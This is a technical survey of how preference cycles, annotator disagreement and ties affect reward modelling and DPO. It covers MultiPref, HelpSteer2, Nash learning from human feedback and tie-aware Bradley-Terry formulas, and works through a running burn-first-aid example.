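Language models now produce many preference labels, and their judgments can form cycles too. In *ELSPR*, Yu, Liu and colleagues (2025) had Qwen2.5-Max compare answers to questions from AlpacaEval, a benchmark for assistants. The model judged each pair in both orders, and the researchers recorded a tie if the order changed the verdict. They found that 67.96% of answers belonged to groups connected in a loop by a chain of wins and ties.

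That figure counts the answers that belong to a loop, not the share of triples that form cycles. If 14 answers are in a perfect order except that the last beats the first, all 14 count. A loop can also include ties. If the judge prefers A+, a slightly improved version of A, to A but ties both with B, the three answers count as a loop, even though a partial order allows this pattern.

Yu and colleagues suspected that such labels make poor training data. Within each group, they ranked the answers by number of wins and kept only the labels that fit the ranking, which left about 80% of the data. Training on the filtered labels reduced the share of answers in cycles from 64.28% to 50.50%, but agreement with people rose by only 0.6%. Consistency doesn't guarantee accuracy, since a judge that always preferred the longer answer would have no cycles. The filter would also discard all three labels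 in the burn cycle, because each answer has one win.

In *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) propose that these inconsistencies come from a mixture of consistent orderings. They had seven open-weight models compare 50 items in each of four tasks: which joke is funnier, whom a runaway car should hit, which city is larger, and which isotope has the longer half-life. The models judged every pair repeatedly, with four wordings of the instructions and the items presented in both orders.

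The researchers tested whether a model that usually prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C at least as often as it makes the stronger of those two choices. Violations were more common than random variation around a single ranking could explain, even with the wording and presentation order held fixed. Some violations were full cycles. For example, GPT-OSS 20B chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but the old woman rather than the athlete.

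Chawla and colleagues then fitted a mixture of up to five Bradley-Terry models, each with its own scores. In most cases, it predicted choices on unseen pairs at least as well as a single model did. The mixture fitted to human answers about the runaway car had one ranking that protected vulnerable people (59% of choices), another that protected high-status people (26%), and a third that covered fewer choices.

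Orders can differ because of confusion about a fact rather than a difference in values. For example, DeepSeek-R1 14B ranked Denver third by population in two of its orders and 41st in the main one. A mixture fitted to labels on the burn answers could likewise contain one order from labelers who value completeness and another from labelers who don't know that ice is harmful.

### How often cycles occur

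None of these studies measured cycles in people's comparisons of assistant responses. Tversky's 31% comes from selected people and materials designed to produce cycles, and the ELSPR figure comes from a language model and a broad definition.

Many preference datasets can't reveal cycles, because a cycle needs labels on at least three pairs of responses to the same prompt, and each response usually appears in only one comparison. OpenAI's labelers for InstructGPT compared several responses to each prompt, but they did so by ranking them, and one person's ranking can't contain a cycle.

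In *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences*, Liu, Long and colleagues (2025) considered every way of dividing labelers among the six possible rankings of three responses and found that about 6% produce a majority cycle. They also proved that with at least three labelers, the probability of at least one cycle approaches 1 exponentially fast as the number of responses grows.

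The proof assumes that labelers draw their rankings at random and independently, and that no response is overwhelmingly better than another. In its more general version, the chance that a random labeler prefers one response to another follows the Bradley-Terry formula exactly. A reward model could therefore represent the whole population's preferences, and the cycles come from the small size of the labeler panel. The theorem concerns a single cycle somewhere among many responses, so it doesn't show that cycles affect many training pairs.

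### Training without single scores

A developer can avoid giving each response a single score by training a preference model that takes a prompt and two responses and predicts how likely people are to prefer the first. Such a model can represent a cycle because its prediction for A and C doesn't have to follow from its predictions for the other pairs.

Without scores, the assistant needs a different goal. In Nash learning from human feedback, which Google DeepMind introduced, the goal is a policy that no other policy beats on average. A policy here means how often the assistant gives each response. As Liu and colleagues describe it, training solves

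max over π of min over π′ of P(π preferred to π′),

where π is the assistant's policy and π′ is a rival's. The solution is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither side can do better by changing only its own policy. In practice, the objective also includes penalties that keep both policies close to a reference model.

Suppose two thirds of labelers prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A. The table shows how often labelers would prefer the assistant's answer to a rival's if the rival always gave the same one of these three answers.

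| Assistant's policy | Rival gives A | Rival gives B | Rival gives C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always A | 50% | 67% | 33% |
| A half the time, B and C a quarter each | 50% | 54% | 46% |
| Each answer a third of the time | 50% | 50% | 50% |

A rival can exploit the first two policies by always giving C, but it can't exploit the third, which gives each answer a third of the time. No policy can guarantee a win rate above 50%, because a rival could copy it, so the third policy is the solution.

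A reward model fitted to the same labels would score the answers equally. In practice, small errors would give one answer a slightly higher score, and reinforcement learning with little or no penalty could make the assistant give that answer every time. Liu and colleagues see mixing as an advantage because it preserves minority preferences. Their view is reasonable when people ask for opinions, but B and C both recommend ice, so an equal mix of the three answers would give two thirds of users harmful advice.

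Liu and colleagues proved when each approach works, assuming that no pair splits labelers exactly evenly:

- Some set of scores matches the majority preference in every pair if and only if there is no cycle. This applies to any scoring method, not just Bradley-Terry. If there is a cycle of any length, there is also one among three responses.
- The Nash solution, without the penalties, is a single response if and only if a majority prefers that response to each of the others. Otherwise, the solution mixes at least three responses.

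The two approaches can disagree even without a cycle. Suppose two of five labelers rank the burn answers A, B, C and the other three rank them C, A, B. A majority prefers C to each of the others, so Nash learning selects C. A has the best average rank, so an assistant fully optimized against a Bradley-Terry reward model gives A. Liu and colleagues consider this a flaw in reward models, but A is arguably the better choice, since every labeler ranks it first or second and two rank C last.

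A cycle also doesn't always make the Nash solution a mixture of answers. Suppose the assistant can write a fourth answer that recommends cool water, explains when to see a doctor and is easy to follow. If a majority prefers it to each of the others, the Nash solution is to give it every time, even though A, B and C still form a cycle. If the majorities were large, a reward model would probably rank the fourth answer first too, and the model's inability to order the other three would matter much less.

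## MultiPref and pairs on which annotators split

When a dataset has only one label per pair, a label for A doesn't show whether everyone else would have agreed or half would have chosen B. MultiPref, a dataset from the Allen Institute for AI, makes such splits visible because four people judged every pair. They could call the responses tied, or choose one and say whether it was slightly or significantly better. According to *ResponseRank* (2025), a paper on preference strength that uses the data, MultiPref has 10,461 pairs, and the official label for each is the majority's choice.

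Taking the majority's choice hides the split again. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) worked from the individual labels and released them for MultiPref and NVIDIA's HelpSteer2, including the HelpSteer2 pairs that NVIDIA had filtered out because labelers disagreed too much.

### How often labelers split

Zhang and colleagues count a pair as diverging if labelers disagreed about which response was better, unless every preference was slight. By this definition, 39% of the pairs in MultiPref diverge and 24% of those in HelpSteer2 do. For HelpSteer2, they inferred preferences from helpfulness ratings instead of direct comparisons, treating a difference of 1 point as a slight preference and a larger difference as a significant one. The two rates therefore don't show that MultiPref's labelers were more divided.

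The definition also covers fairly mild disagreements. A pair can qualify if one labeler significantly prefers A, another slightly prefers B and the other two call it a tie. Among the pairs the researchers set aside for testing, labelers significantly preferred opposite responses in 74 of 500 MultiPref pairs (15%) and 69 of 576 HelpSteer2 pairs (12%). Pairs in which each response has a different serious fault are more likely to be in this smaller group.

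Four labels are also a small sample. If people are evenly divided over a pair, four randomly chosen labelers will still all agree 12.5% of the time. If 70% of people prefer A, four labelers will split two to two 26% of the time.

### What labelers split over

Zhang and colleagues read diverging pairs to find out why labelers disagreed, and sorted the causes into ten categories. A pair can have several causes, so the shares add up to about 160%. The table shows the largest category and those that concern ambiguity, errors and refusals.

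| Cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Level of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Ambiguous prompt | 20% | 22% |
| Errors in the responses | 14% | 24% |
| Comparing two refusals | 20% | 0% |
| Refusing for safety reasons | 16% | 0% |
| Complying against refusing | 5% | 4% |

These shares are rough estimates. The researchers developed the categories on 100 pairs from each dataset, and three team members labeled 50 more, so the difference between 14% and 24% could be due to chance. The three agreed only moderately about the causes, with a kappa of about 0.6.

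Labelers may split over an error in a response because some of them miss it, or because they all see it but disagree about how much it matters. One HelpSteer2 prompt asks for an efficient way to find a generator of a mathematical group. One response recommends Pollard's rho algorithm and the other the sieve of Eratosthenes, but neither method finds a generator by itself. A labeler who doesn't know this has to choose on other grounds. Zhang and colleagues sometimes call this category of disagreement "annotation errors", but a labeler who notices a mistake in a response and still prefers that response hasn't made an annotation error.

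Labelers can disagree about refusals even when none of them has overlooked anything. In one MultiPref pair, a user is designing a video game about overthrowing the US government. One response refuses to help and the other discusses the idea. When both responses refuse, labelers have to compare smaller differences, such as how much each one lectures the user. MultiPref probably has more of these cases because some of its prompts come from an Anthropic harmlessness dataset.

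Language models used as judges seem less divided than people. On MultiPref pairs where people disagreed about whether to comply or refuse, the researchers' judge chose the response that complied 68% of the time and the refusal 18% of the time. When both responses were refusals, it preferred the one that encouraged the user to seek professional help 77% of the time and the other 12% of the time. A developer who uses such a judge would get a confident label for a pair that divides people.

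None of the ten categories covers omissions. The burn pair would presumably be classified under errors, because B recommends ice, and under level of detail, because A says less. A labeler who chose B for its advice about doctors would then seem to just prefer longer answers. Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreements come from individual preferences rather than mistakes. That is plausible, but some of the disagreement they attribute to style may be about missing content.

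### How reward models scored the split pairs

Zhang and colleagues trained two Bradley-Terry reward models for each dataset from an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model. They trained one on majority labels and the other on every individual label. They then measured the probability each model assigned to its higher-scored response being preferred. Ideally, this probability would be high when labelers agreed on a winner and close to 50% when they agreed on a tie or split evenly.

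| MultiPref test pairs | Trained on majority labels | Trained on all labels |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody opposed the majority's choice | 79% | 67% |
| Most labelers chose a tie | 66% | 58% |
| Diverging | 80% | 66% |
| Diverging, with significant preferences both ways | 82% | 69% |

The model trained on majority labels was as confident about diverging pairs as about pairs on which annotators agreed. The model trained on all labels was less confident about both groups, with almost no difference between them. On HelpSteer2, both models were 3 or 4 percentage points less confident about diverging pairs.

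The Bradley-Terry loss for an evenly split pair is lowest when the reward gap is 0, but these were new pairs, so the model had to predict from the text alone how people would vote. The gaps were plausibly larger for diverging pairs because their responses tend to differ a lot. A refusal and a full answer, for example, have little in common, and a model that has learned to favor one kind of response will score them far apart. Two tied responses are often similar, which would explain why their gaps were smaller.

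### Learning a spread as well as a score

A distributional reward model predicts a range of possible scores for each response instead of a single score. The main version that Zhang and colleagues tested predicts a mean and standard deviation for each response, and the difference between the two responses' scores follows a bell curve. A difference of less than 0.5 in either direction counts as a tie, one between 0.5 and 1.5 as a slight preference, and one above 1.5 as a significant preference. Training adjusts the means and standard deviations so that the predicted share of each label matches the labelers' choices.

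Suppose two answers have the same mean. The shares then depend on the spread of the difference between their scores:

| Spread of the difference | A significantly better | A slightly better | Tie | B slightly better | B significantly better |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0% | 16% | 68% | 16% | 0% |
| 2 | 23% | 17% | 20% | 17% | 23% |

A Bradley-Terry model would give both pairs a gap of 0. The distributional model can distinguish the first pair, which labelers mostly see as a tie, from the second, on which they disagree strongly.

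The researchers used AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, to test whether models could detect diverging pairs. AUROC is the probability that a model rates a randomly chosen diverging pair as more divisive than a randomly chosen agreed pair, so guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1. For ordinary reward models, the researchers treated a smaller reward gap between the two responses as a sign of disagreement.

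On MultiPref, the ordinary model trained on majority labels scored 0.458 and the distributional model scored 0.615. The two were equally good at predicting which response people preferred. On HelpSteer2, a version of the distributional model that predicted the share of labelers giving each rating from 1 to 5 scored 0.648, and the best ordinary model scored 0.489. An existing 70-billion-parameter reward model scored only 0.400 on MultiPref, so size alone didn't help.

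Even so, a score of 0.615 means the model puts the two pairs in the wrong order about 38% of the time. Zhang and colleagues suggest using such a model to flag divisive pairs for removal or special handling, because it costs less than hiring several labelers for every pair, but the model would miss many divisive pairs.

Differently flawed pairs may be especially hard for this method. A labeler who gives accuracy more weight rates A higher and B lower, so the two scores move in opposite directions. If the accuracy weight varies with a standard deviation of 0.1, the illustrative burn scores have a spread of 0.3 for A and 0.2 for B. The difference between them has a spread of 0.5, compared with 0.36 if the two scores varied independently. During training, the model allows for scores that rise and fall together but not for scores that move in opposite directions, so it can fit a split like this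 only by exaggerating the spread of each answer's score.

### A split vote and a shared tie

Suppose two of four labelers choose A and two choose B. All four may be certain of their choice but have different priorities, or two of them may not know that ice is harmful. If all four choose a tie, they may think the answers are equally good or find them incomparable.

One way to investigate is to ask the same people again, then run the small-improvement test by showing them B alongside A+. The table lists the expected results.

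| First labels | What the labelers think | Asked again | B against A+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two for A, two for B | Accuracy matters more to two of them, completeness to the others | Same choices | Still split |
| Two for A, two for B | Two don't know that ice is harmful | Same choices | Still split |
| Two for A, two for B | The answers are equal, so they pick at random | Choices change | A+ wins |
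| Four ties | The answers are equal | Ties | A+ wins |
| Four ties | The answers are incomparable | Ties | Ties |

Repeating the question reveals random picks, but labelers have to give reasons before the first two rows can be told apart. Someone who writes "B tells you when to see a doctor, and ice is fine" doesn't know that ice is bad for burns, while someone who writes "the ice is bad, but missing a serious burn is worse" knows this and has weighed the two flaws. Reasons also help with the last row, where the ties could instead come from a difference too small to notice.

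*Position* (Xu, Santosh and Plank, 2025) similarly distinguishes ties from what it calls human label variation, meaning legitimate disagreement between labelers as opposed to mistakes such as misreading the instructions. If several labelers choose a tie, the paper treats this as shared indifference, not variation. It also argues that ties aren't noise, because some options are roughly equivalent and others are incomparable.

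Incomparability is neither variation in preferences nor indifference. Labelers who all find A and B incomparable agree, so there is no variation. But they aren't indifferent either, because indifferent people would prefer A+ to B. The paper recommends recording "A", "B" or "tie", which would store incomparable pairs as ties. It also suggests that many ties may mean preferences hardly matter in that part of the data. That would be wrong for labelers who chose a tie because they considered both the ice and the missing advice serious.

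Analysts can at least separate splits from ties. *PLC-DPO* (2026), a paper on training with noisy labels, sorts MultiPref's pairs by whether the labels were unanimous, a minority of annotators dissented, or a tie was the most common label.

Asking whether each response is acceptable can also show how deep a split is. In *Hidden Consensus*, Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026) had 20 people in Malaysia judge three responses to each of 107 prompts and explain every judgment. On 79% of the prompts, more than one response was accepted by at least two of the three people assigned to the prompt. For example, Malaysia's independence could be dated to 1957, when Malaya became independent, or to 1963, when Malaysia was formed. A preference label would have made one of those answers look worse.

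The 79% is weaker evidence than it seems. Labelers accepted 65% of all responses, and if they had done so at random, about 80% of prompts would have passed the same test. The written reasons are more informative because they show whether labelers accepted two responses for different reasons or just had low standards.

### Training on the share of votes

A developer with several labels per pair can train on the share of labelers who chose each response. If s is the share who chose A and P is the predicted probability of choosing A, the loss is

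loss = −s × ln P − (1 − s) × ln(1 − P).

When three of four labelers choose A and the reward model is trained on that 75% share, the loss is lowest when A's reward is 1.1 higher than B's. With a majority label, the loss keeps falling as the gap widens. If every pair has the same number of labels, training on the share is equivalent to training on all the labels separately.

Fang, Han and colleagues (2026) compared the two methods in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*. They tested a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on RewardBench and PPE-P, a benchmark of human preferences. The Brier score is the average squared error of the predicted probabilities, so lower is better. Always predicting 50% would score 0.25.

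| Training data | RewardBench accuracy | PPE-P accuracy | PPE-P Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| MultiPref, vote shares | 71.7% | 59.3% | 0.236 |
| MultiPref, majority labels | 75.9% | 57.1% | 0.295 |
| HelpSteer3, vote shares | 79.4% | 60.9% | 0.267 |
| HelpSteer3, majority labels | 77.7% | 60.3% | 0.285 |

With MultiPref, training on vote shares made the model worse on RewardBench but better at predicting people's preferences. Training on majority labels made it so overconfident that its probabilities were less accurate than a constant 50%. With HelpSteer3, training on vote shares was better on every measure in the table, though the Brier score was still above 0.25. The gains in accuracy on PPE-P are small, so the main benefit seems to be more realistic confidence.

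Many datasets have only one label per pair, so Padmakumar, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond the Binary*, asked a language model for 10 judgments on each pair and used a smaller margin in the loss when those judgments were divided. On prompts with several correct answers, this raised the correlation between the reward model's predictions and estimated human vote shares from 0.572 to 0.626. However, ten samples from one model may not disagree the way ten people would.

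Vote shares also don't show whether votes split because two answers mean the same thing or because people's tastes differ. In an example from the paper, people asked to name the best season may split evenly between "fall" and "autumn" or between "fall" and "summer".

Adding a spread to each score doesn't solve this if the data contain only choices. Fang and colleagues point out that doubling every mean and every spread leaves all the predicted choices unchanged. Zhang and colleagues' model has fixed cutoffs for ties and preference strengths, so doubling the spread would change how many ties it predicts. Fang and colleagues instead add two labels for each response, recording whether the response meets a low and a high standard of quality.

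A model trained on MultiPref with these extra labels reached 80.4% on RewardBench. But another language model produced the labels, so the improvement may partly come from that model's ability to identify good responses. On PPE-P, the trained model's accuracy was 58.2%, slightly below the 59.3% from vote shares alone.

*Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) proposes keeping several reward functions instead of one. For each pair, the share of functions that favor one response should match the share of labelers who favor it. Each function has a consistent viewpoint and leads to its own policy. If labelers split evenly over the burn pair, half the functions would favor the accurate answer and half the complete one. The developer would then have to decide which policy to use when someone asks about a burn.

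## Tie-aware Bradley-Terry models and their use in DPO

A developer can train on ties instead of discarding them by using an extension of the Bradley-Terry model. Rao and Kupper published one in 1967, and Davidson published another in 1970. Both keep a single score for each response and add one parameter that controls how common ties are.

### Rao and Kupper's threshold

Rao and Kupper reasoned that a judge can't detect very small differences. Suppose a labeler perceives the reward gap d plus some random error, which follows the logistic distribution behind the Bradley-Terry formula. The labeler picks A if the perceived gap is above a threshold α, picks B if it is below −α, and otherwise declares a tie. A's chance of winning is then the Bradley-Terry probability for a gap of d − α. With ν = e^α, the three probabilities are

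P(A preferred) = 1 / (1 + ν e^(−d)),

P(B preferred) = 1 / (1 + ν e^d),

P(tie) = (ν² − 1) / [(1 + ν e^(−d)) (1 + ν e^d)].

The third is what remains after subtracting the first two from 1. If ν is 1, the threshold is 0 and ties disappear.

If the reward gap is 1 and ν is 3 (a threshold of about 1.10), A wins with probability 1/2.104, or 0.475, and B wins with probability 1/9.155, or 0.109. The probability of a tie is 8/(2.104 × 9.155), or 0.415.

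### Davidson's geometric mean

At a gap of 1, the Bradley-Terry formula gives A odds of e to 1, or 2.72 to 1, against B. Davidson set out to keep those odds the same once ties were possible, whereas Rao and Kupper's formula changes them to 4.35 to 1.

Davidson also wanted the chance of a tie to be proportional to the geometric mean of the two chances of winning:

P(tie) = 2ν √(P(A preferred) × P(B preferred)).

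The first requirement makes B's chance e^(−d) times A's, so the chance of a tie is 2ν e^(−d/2) times A's. Since the three have to add up to 1,

P(A preferred) = 1 / (1 + e^(−d) + 2ν e^(−d/2)).

With a gap of 1 and a ν of 1, A wins with probability 0.387, B wins with probability 0.143, and they tie with probability 0.470. Among the labels that name a winner, A gets 73%, as it would under Bradley-Terry, compared with 81% under Rao and Kupper's formula.

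The two formulas also differ in how quickly ties become rare:

| Reward gap | Rao-Kupper, ν = 3 (A / tie / B) | Davidson, ν = 1 (A / tie / B) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25% / 50% / 25% | 25% / 50% / 25% |
| 1 | 47.5% / 41.5% / 10.9% | 38.7% / 47.0% / 14.3% |
| 3 | 87.0% / 11.4% / 1.6% | 66.8% / 29.8% / 3.3% |

When ν is 1, Davidson's formula gives the same probabilities as two independent Bradley-Terry judgments, each with half the reward gap, where a disagreement counts as a tie. This seems closer to a labeler torn between accuracy and completeness than to one who can't see a difference. But ties are still most likely when the reward gap is 0, so under this formula, too, a tie is evidence that the scores are close.

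### Ties in the DPO loss

Chen, Yang and colleagues (2024) put both formulas into DPO in *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties*, calling the results DPO-RK and DPO-D. The reward gap is the same as in ordinary DPO. The loss is −ln P(winner preferred) for a pair with a winner and −ln P(tie) for a tied pair. They assumed that equally good responses tie half the time, which sets ν to 3 for DPO-RK and 1 for DPO-D.

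The table shows how strongly each label widens (positive values) or narrows (negative values) the winner's reward lead, leaving out the constant β.

| Label and method | Gap of 0 | Gap of 1 | Gap of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Win, ordinary DPO | 0.50 | 0.27 | 0.05 |
| Win, DPO-RK | 0.75 | 0.52 | 0.13 |
| Win, DPO-D | 0.50 | 0.38 | 0.18 |
| Tie, DPO-RK | 0 | −0.37 | −0.85 |
| Tie, DPO-D | 0 | −0.12 | −0.32 |

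Ordinary DPO has no label for ties. A developer who includes a tied pair anyway must mark one response as the winner, and training then raises that response's probability relative to the other's.

DPO scores measure change from the reference model, so a gap of 0 means that the ratio between the two responses' probabilities hasn't changed, not that the assistant writes both equally often. If the reference model writes answer B twice as often as answer A, an assistant that fits a tie perfectly will too. Labeling the burn answers a tie therefore trains the assistant to keep the reference model's balance between the ice answer and the one with missing advice.

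### Tied translations and summaries

To test the variants on translation, Chen and colleagues had a 7-billion-parameter model write 32 translations of each sentence and scored them with BLEURT, an automatic measure of translation quality. They used the best- and worst-scoring translations as a clear pair and the two non-identical translations with the closest scores as a tied pair. This gave about 16,000 pairs of each kind for Chinese to English and about 800 for French to English.

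For summaries of Reddit posts, the researchers trained a model with ordinary DPO on existing human preferences, then used it to find the pair with the smallest reward gap for each post. They treated these pairs, about 14,000 in all, as ties. To check whether the order within the tied pairs was arbitrary, they swapped the winner and loser in every one and retrained with ordinary DPO. The new model did about as well as the old one (60.9% against 58.6%), which is consistent with an arbitrary order.

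The next table gives each method's best result and how far the model had moved from the reference model to reach it, measured by KL divergence. It leaves out one Chinese-English run that scored 67.7 by writing translations three times too long.

| Training | Chinese-English BLEURT | KL divergence | Summaries preferred to human ones | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, clear pairs only | 67.1 | 29.0 | 71.5% | 57.1 |
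| DPO, with tied pairs | 66.6 | 18.2 | 69.5% | 70.7 |
| DPO-RK, with tied pairs | 67.1 | 11.7 | 68.0% | 12.5 |
| DPO-D, with tied pairs | 67.1 | 13.3 | 71.5% | 54.1 |

In Chinese-English translation, adding ties to the training data lowered ordinary DPO's score by half a point. The tie-aware variants, DPO-RK and DPO-D, avoided this loss and matched DPO trained only on clear pairs, while staying much closer to the reference model. In summarization, the methods' best win rates are too close to rank them, because each rate comes from 256 summaries and has a standard error of about 3 points. The difference is clearer when all three methods use a β of 0.3 and train with ties, where ordinary DPO won 58.6% of comparisons, DPO-RK 68.0% and DPO-D 68.8%.

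The French-English results are less encouraging. All four methods had best BLEURT scores between 76.4 and 76.6, so ties did little harm in the first place. DPO-RK's best run also produced translations about 20% too long and scored 31 for word overlap with the reference translations, compared with about 39 for ordinary DPO.

The variants learned to recognize ties. Chen and colleagues used the Rao-Kupper formula to classify new Chinese-English pairs as wins or ties. With a β of 0.1, a model trained by ordinary DPO on clear pairs identified only 33% of the ties. It usually gave a strong preference for one response. DPO-RK identified 72% of the ties, but its accuracy on clear pairs was 75%, compared with 87% for ordinary DPO.

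All these ties were pairs with nearly equal scores on a single scale, as both formulas assume. The experiments show that the formulas work when a tie means a small gap in scores, but they didn't include ties that mean something else. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that they had no substantial dataset of ties labeled by humans, because labeling guidelines usually rule out ties, a practice that may itself bias the labels.

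*Reward Learning From Preference With Ties* (2024) also lacked tie labels, so it used language models to label ties in an Anthropic dataset of more than 160,000 pairs. Llama labeled 847 pairs as ties and Qwen labeled 3,553, so no single tie threshold would fit both labelers.

### Equal scores in UltraFeedback

In *TODO*, Guo, Yin and colleagues (2025) arrived at the same formula as DPO-RK but with a threshold of 0.5 instead of 1.10. At that threshold, equally good responses tie about 24% of the time. They counted two UltraFeedback responses as tied if GPT-4's ratings gave them the same combined score. By that definition, 17.0% of UltraFeedback's pairs are ties, according to an earlier version of the paper, *TODO* (2024).

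Guo and colleagues trained two models on sets of 20,000 pairs with different shares of ties, then had GPT-4 Turbo score their answers on MT Bench, a set of open-ended questions:

| Share of ties | Mistral 7B, DPO | Mistral 7B, TODO | Llama 3 8B, DPO | Llama 3 8B, TODO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 6.46 | 6.74 | 6.69 | 6.74 |
| 10% | 6.35 | 6.62 | 6.52 | 6.67 |
| 20% | 6.20 | 6.41 | 6.73 | 6.91 |
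| 30% | 6.14 | 6.24 | 6.71 | 6.69 |

TODO beat DPO in seven of the eight comparisons, though the paper describes TODO's lead as consistent. For Mistral, TODO did best with no ties, so its advantage there must come from the threshold's effect on pairs with a winner. For Llama, a 20% share of ties gave the best result, but the differences are small and don't follow a steady pattern.

The paper also tests both methods with ties labeled by people in Chatbot Arena. When 17% of the training pairs were ties, TODO predicted 78.47% of the test preferences correctly and DPO 76.33%. Without ties, TODO scored 76.80% and DPO 77.47%. This is better evidence that tie labels from people can help, though the test used one model and the difference was about two points.

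Two responses with equal combined scores are tied in a different way from the near-identical translations. If GPT-4 lowers A's total for its omission as much as it lowers B's for the ice, TODO treats the burn pair as tied and trains the assistant to keep the gap at 0. A gap of 0 is right only if the formula for combining the ratings is right.

A judge can also give two responses equal scores and still prefer one. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026), GPT-5 rated responses one at a time from 0 to 100 and scored both responses equally in 59.8% of 7,000 pairs. When it compared the responses directly, with a tie allowed, it declared a tie in only 3.9%. Among pairs with equal scores but a known better response, the direct comparison chose one response 97.9% of the time and was right 78.5% of the time. Many equal-score ties may therefore be pairs that a labeler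 could rank. The later *PLC-DPO* still uses such pairs to test its handling of ties, replacing 5% to 30% of its UltraFeedback training pairs with equal-score pairs and choosing the winners at random.

### "Slightly better" as a probability

*Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback* (Liu, Pan and colleagues, 2024) keeps the Bradley-Terry formula but makes each label a number z between 0 and 1, such as 1 for "A is better", 0.75 for "A is slightly better" and 0.5 for "the same". Training uses the vote-share loss, with z in place of the share of labelers who chose A. "Slightly better" therefore corresponds to a reward gap of 1.10 and "the same" to a gap of 0.

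Liu and colleagues suggest telling labelers that "slightly better" means 75% of the population would prefer that response. Their theory assumes that labels match the population's preference on average. For example, if 80% of people prefer A, labelers with three options could choose "A is better" (counted as 1) 60% of the time and "the same" (counted as 0.5) 40% of the time, since 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.8.

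This changes the labeler's task from judging the answers to predicting a vote. Someone who knows that ice is harmful, but expects most people not to know this, should call B slightly better. As with vote shares, an average of 0.5 could mean that the labelers agreed on a tie or that they split evenly.

The researchers tested the method with labels from a large reward model, whose predicted probabilities they converted into two, three or five levels. Finer labels improved the trained reward models' accuracy on RewardBench. A small Llama model scored 76.7% with two levels, 80.2% with three and 81.0% with five. A small Gemma model rose from 82.4% with two levels to 85.8% with three, but five levels brought no further gain. The procedure guaranteed that the labels were right on average, so the experiment doesn't show whether labels from people would be too.

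A second experiment kept the number of pairs fixed and varied the share of ties. In most cases, accuracy on pairs like the training data was slightly higher with some ties than with none, but RewardBench results showed no clear pattern. When every pair was a tie, Llama's RewardBench accuracy fell to 44.2%, because a model can fit those labels perfectly by giving every response the same score.

Liu and colleagues also argue against using Rao and Kupper's formula for reward models. They say that it needs an extra parameter, and more for a five-level scale, and that a reward model only has to score responses well, not predict ties. The second point is fair for training, but a developer who wants to find pairs that labelers can't rank does need to predict ties.

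### Thresholds learned from the labels

Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Preferences*, answer the objection about extra parameters by learning the thresholds from the data. Their model divides reward gaps into intervals, one for each level from "much worse" to "much better", with "approximately equal or unsure" in the middle. With one threshold on each side of 0, their model is the same as Rao and Kupper's.

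On NVIDIA's HelpSteer2 data, the best version raised a Llama model's average on RewardBench to 84.3%, compared with 80.2% for Meta's margin loss and 75.7% for NVIDIA's scaled loss. Its advantage was less consistent across three base models and two datasets, where it had the best RewardBench average in three of the six combinations.

Afsharrad and colleagues put more emphasis on how badly reward models err. When the Llama model ranked a RewardBench pair wrongly, it favored the worse response by an average of 0.50, compared with 3.83 for a plain Bradley-Terry model. Part of that drop may reflect scale. Training penalizes large thresholds to stop thresholds and scores from growing together without limit, and this penalty probably keeps all the reward gaps small, including the correct ones.

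We can learn little about ties from these results. NVIDIA's labelers had no tie option, and a label of 0 could arise only from averaging opposite preferences. The middle interval also combines "equal" with "unsure", so it would not distinguish these two reasons for not choosing, even with suitable data.

### Whether ties follow small gaps

If a tie means a small gap, ties should be more common between closely matched competitors. Lee found this in Chatbot Arena data, where the tie rate for a pair of models correlated with the winner's margin at −0.575.

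In *Drawing Conclusions from Draws*, Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) analyzed 106,000 votes from the same site and found that ties were about equally common however far apart the models' ratings were, except that they were 4% to 11% less likely in the tenth of pairings with the largest rating gaps. The type of question mattered more. Ties were 1.37 times as likely on questions that GPT-4.1 rated easiest and 1.35 times as likely on the most objective ones. Ignoring ties when updating the ratings improved predictions of later votes by a relative 0.5% to 3.0%, depending on the rating system.

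Lee's correlation comes from a few dozen heavily sampled pairs, so the larger study is probably a better guide to the site as a whole. But neither study measured the gap between two responses. A strong model and a weak one can both name the capital of France, and their answers deserve a tie. Two equally rated models can also produce a pair like A and B. To test whether labelers tie responses because their scores are close, researchers would have to change the responses themselves.

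### How large an improvement a tie can survive

A single score with a threshold can produce the judgments in the small-improvement argument, but only if the improvement is at most twice the threshold. Suppose a labeler calls two responses tied whenever their scores differ by at most t. If A and A+ both tie with B, each is within t of B, so they differ from each other by at most 2t. The labeler notices the improvement when comparing A+ with A if it is more than t, so an improvement between t and 2t can produce all three judgments.

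A developer can use this limit without knowing t by improving A twice. A+ says what to cover the burn with, and A++ also tells the user to take off any rings before the hand swells. Neither mentions a doctor. If the labeler prefers A+ to A and A++ to A+, each improvement is worth more than t. A++ is then more than 2t above A, so B can't be within t of both A and A++.

| | A+ against A | A++ against A+ | A against B | A++ against B |
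|---|---|---|---|---|
| One score, B equal to A | A+ wins | A++ wins | Tie | A++ wins |
| One score, B equal to A+ | A+ wins | A++ wins | B wins | A++ wins |
| A and A++ both incomparable with B | A+ wins | A++ wins | Tie | Tie |

Real labelers aren't this consistent, but the same reasoning applies to how often they choose a tie. In both classic formulas, ties become rarer as the gap between scores grows. B's score must differ from A's or A++'s by at least half the gap between A and A++, and that half is at least as large as the smaller of the steps from A to A+ and from A+ to A++. So if labelers tie A+ with A 25% of the time and A++ with A+ 25% of the time, B's tie rates with A and A++ can't both exceed 25%. If both were 50%, that would be evidence against a single score, whatever the value of ν.

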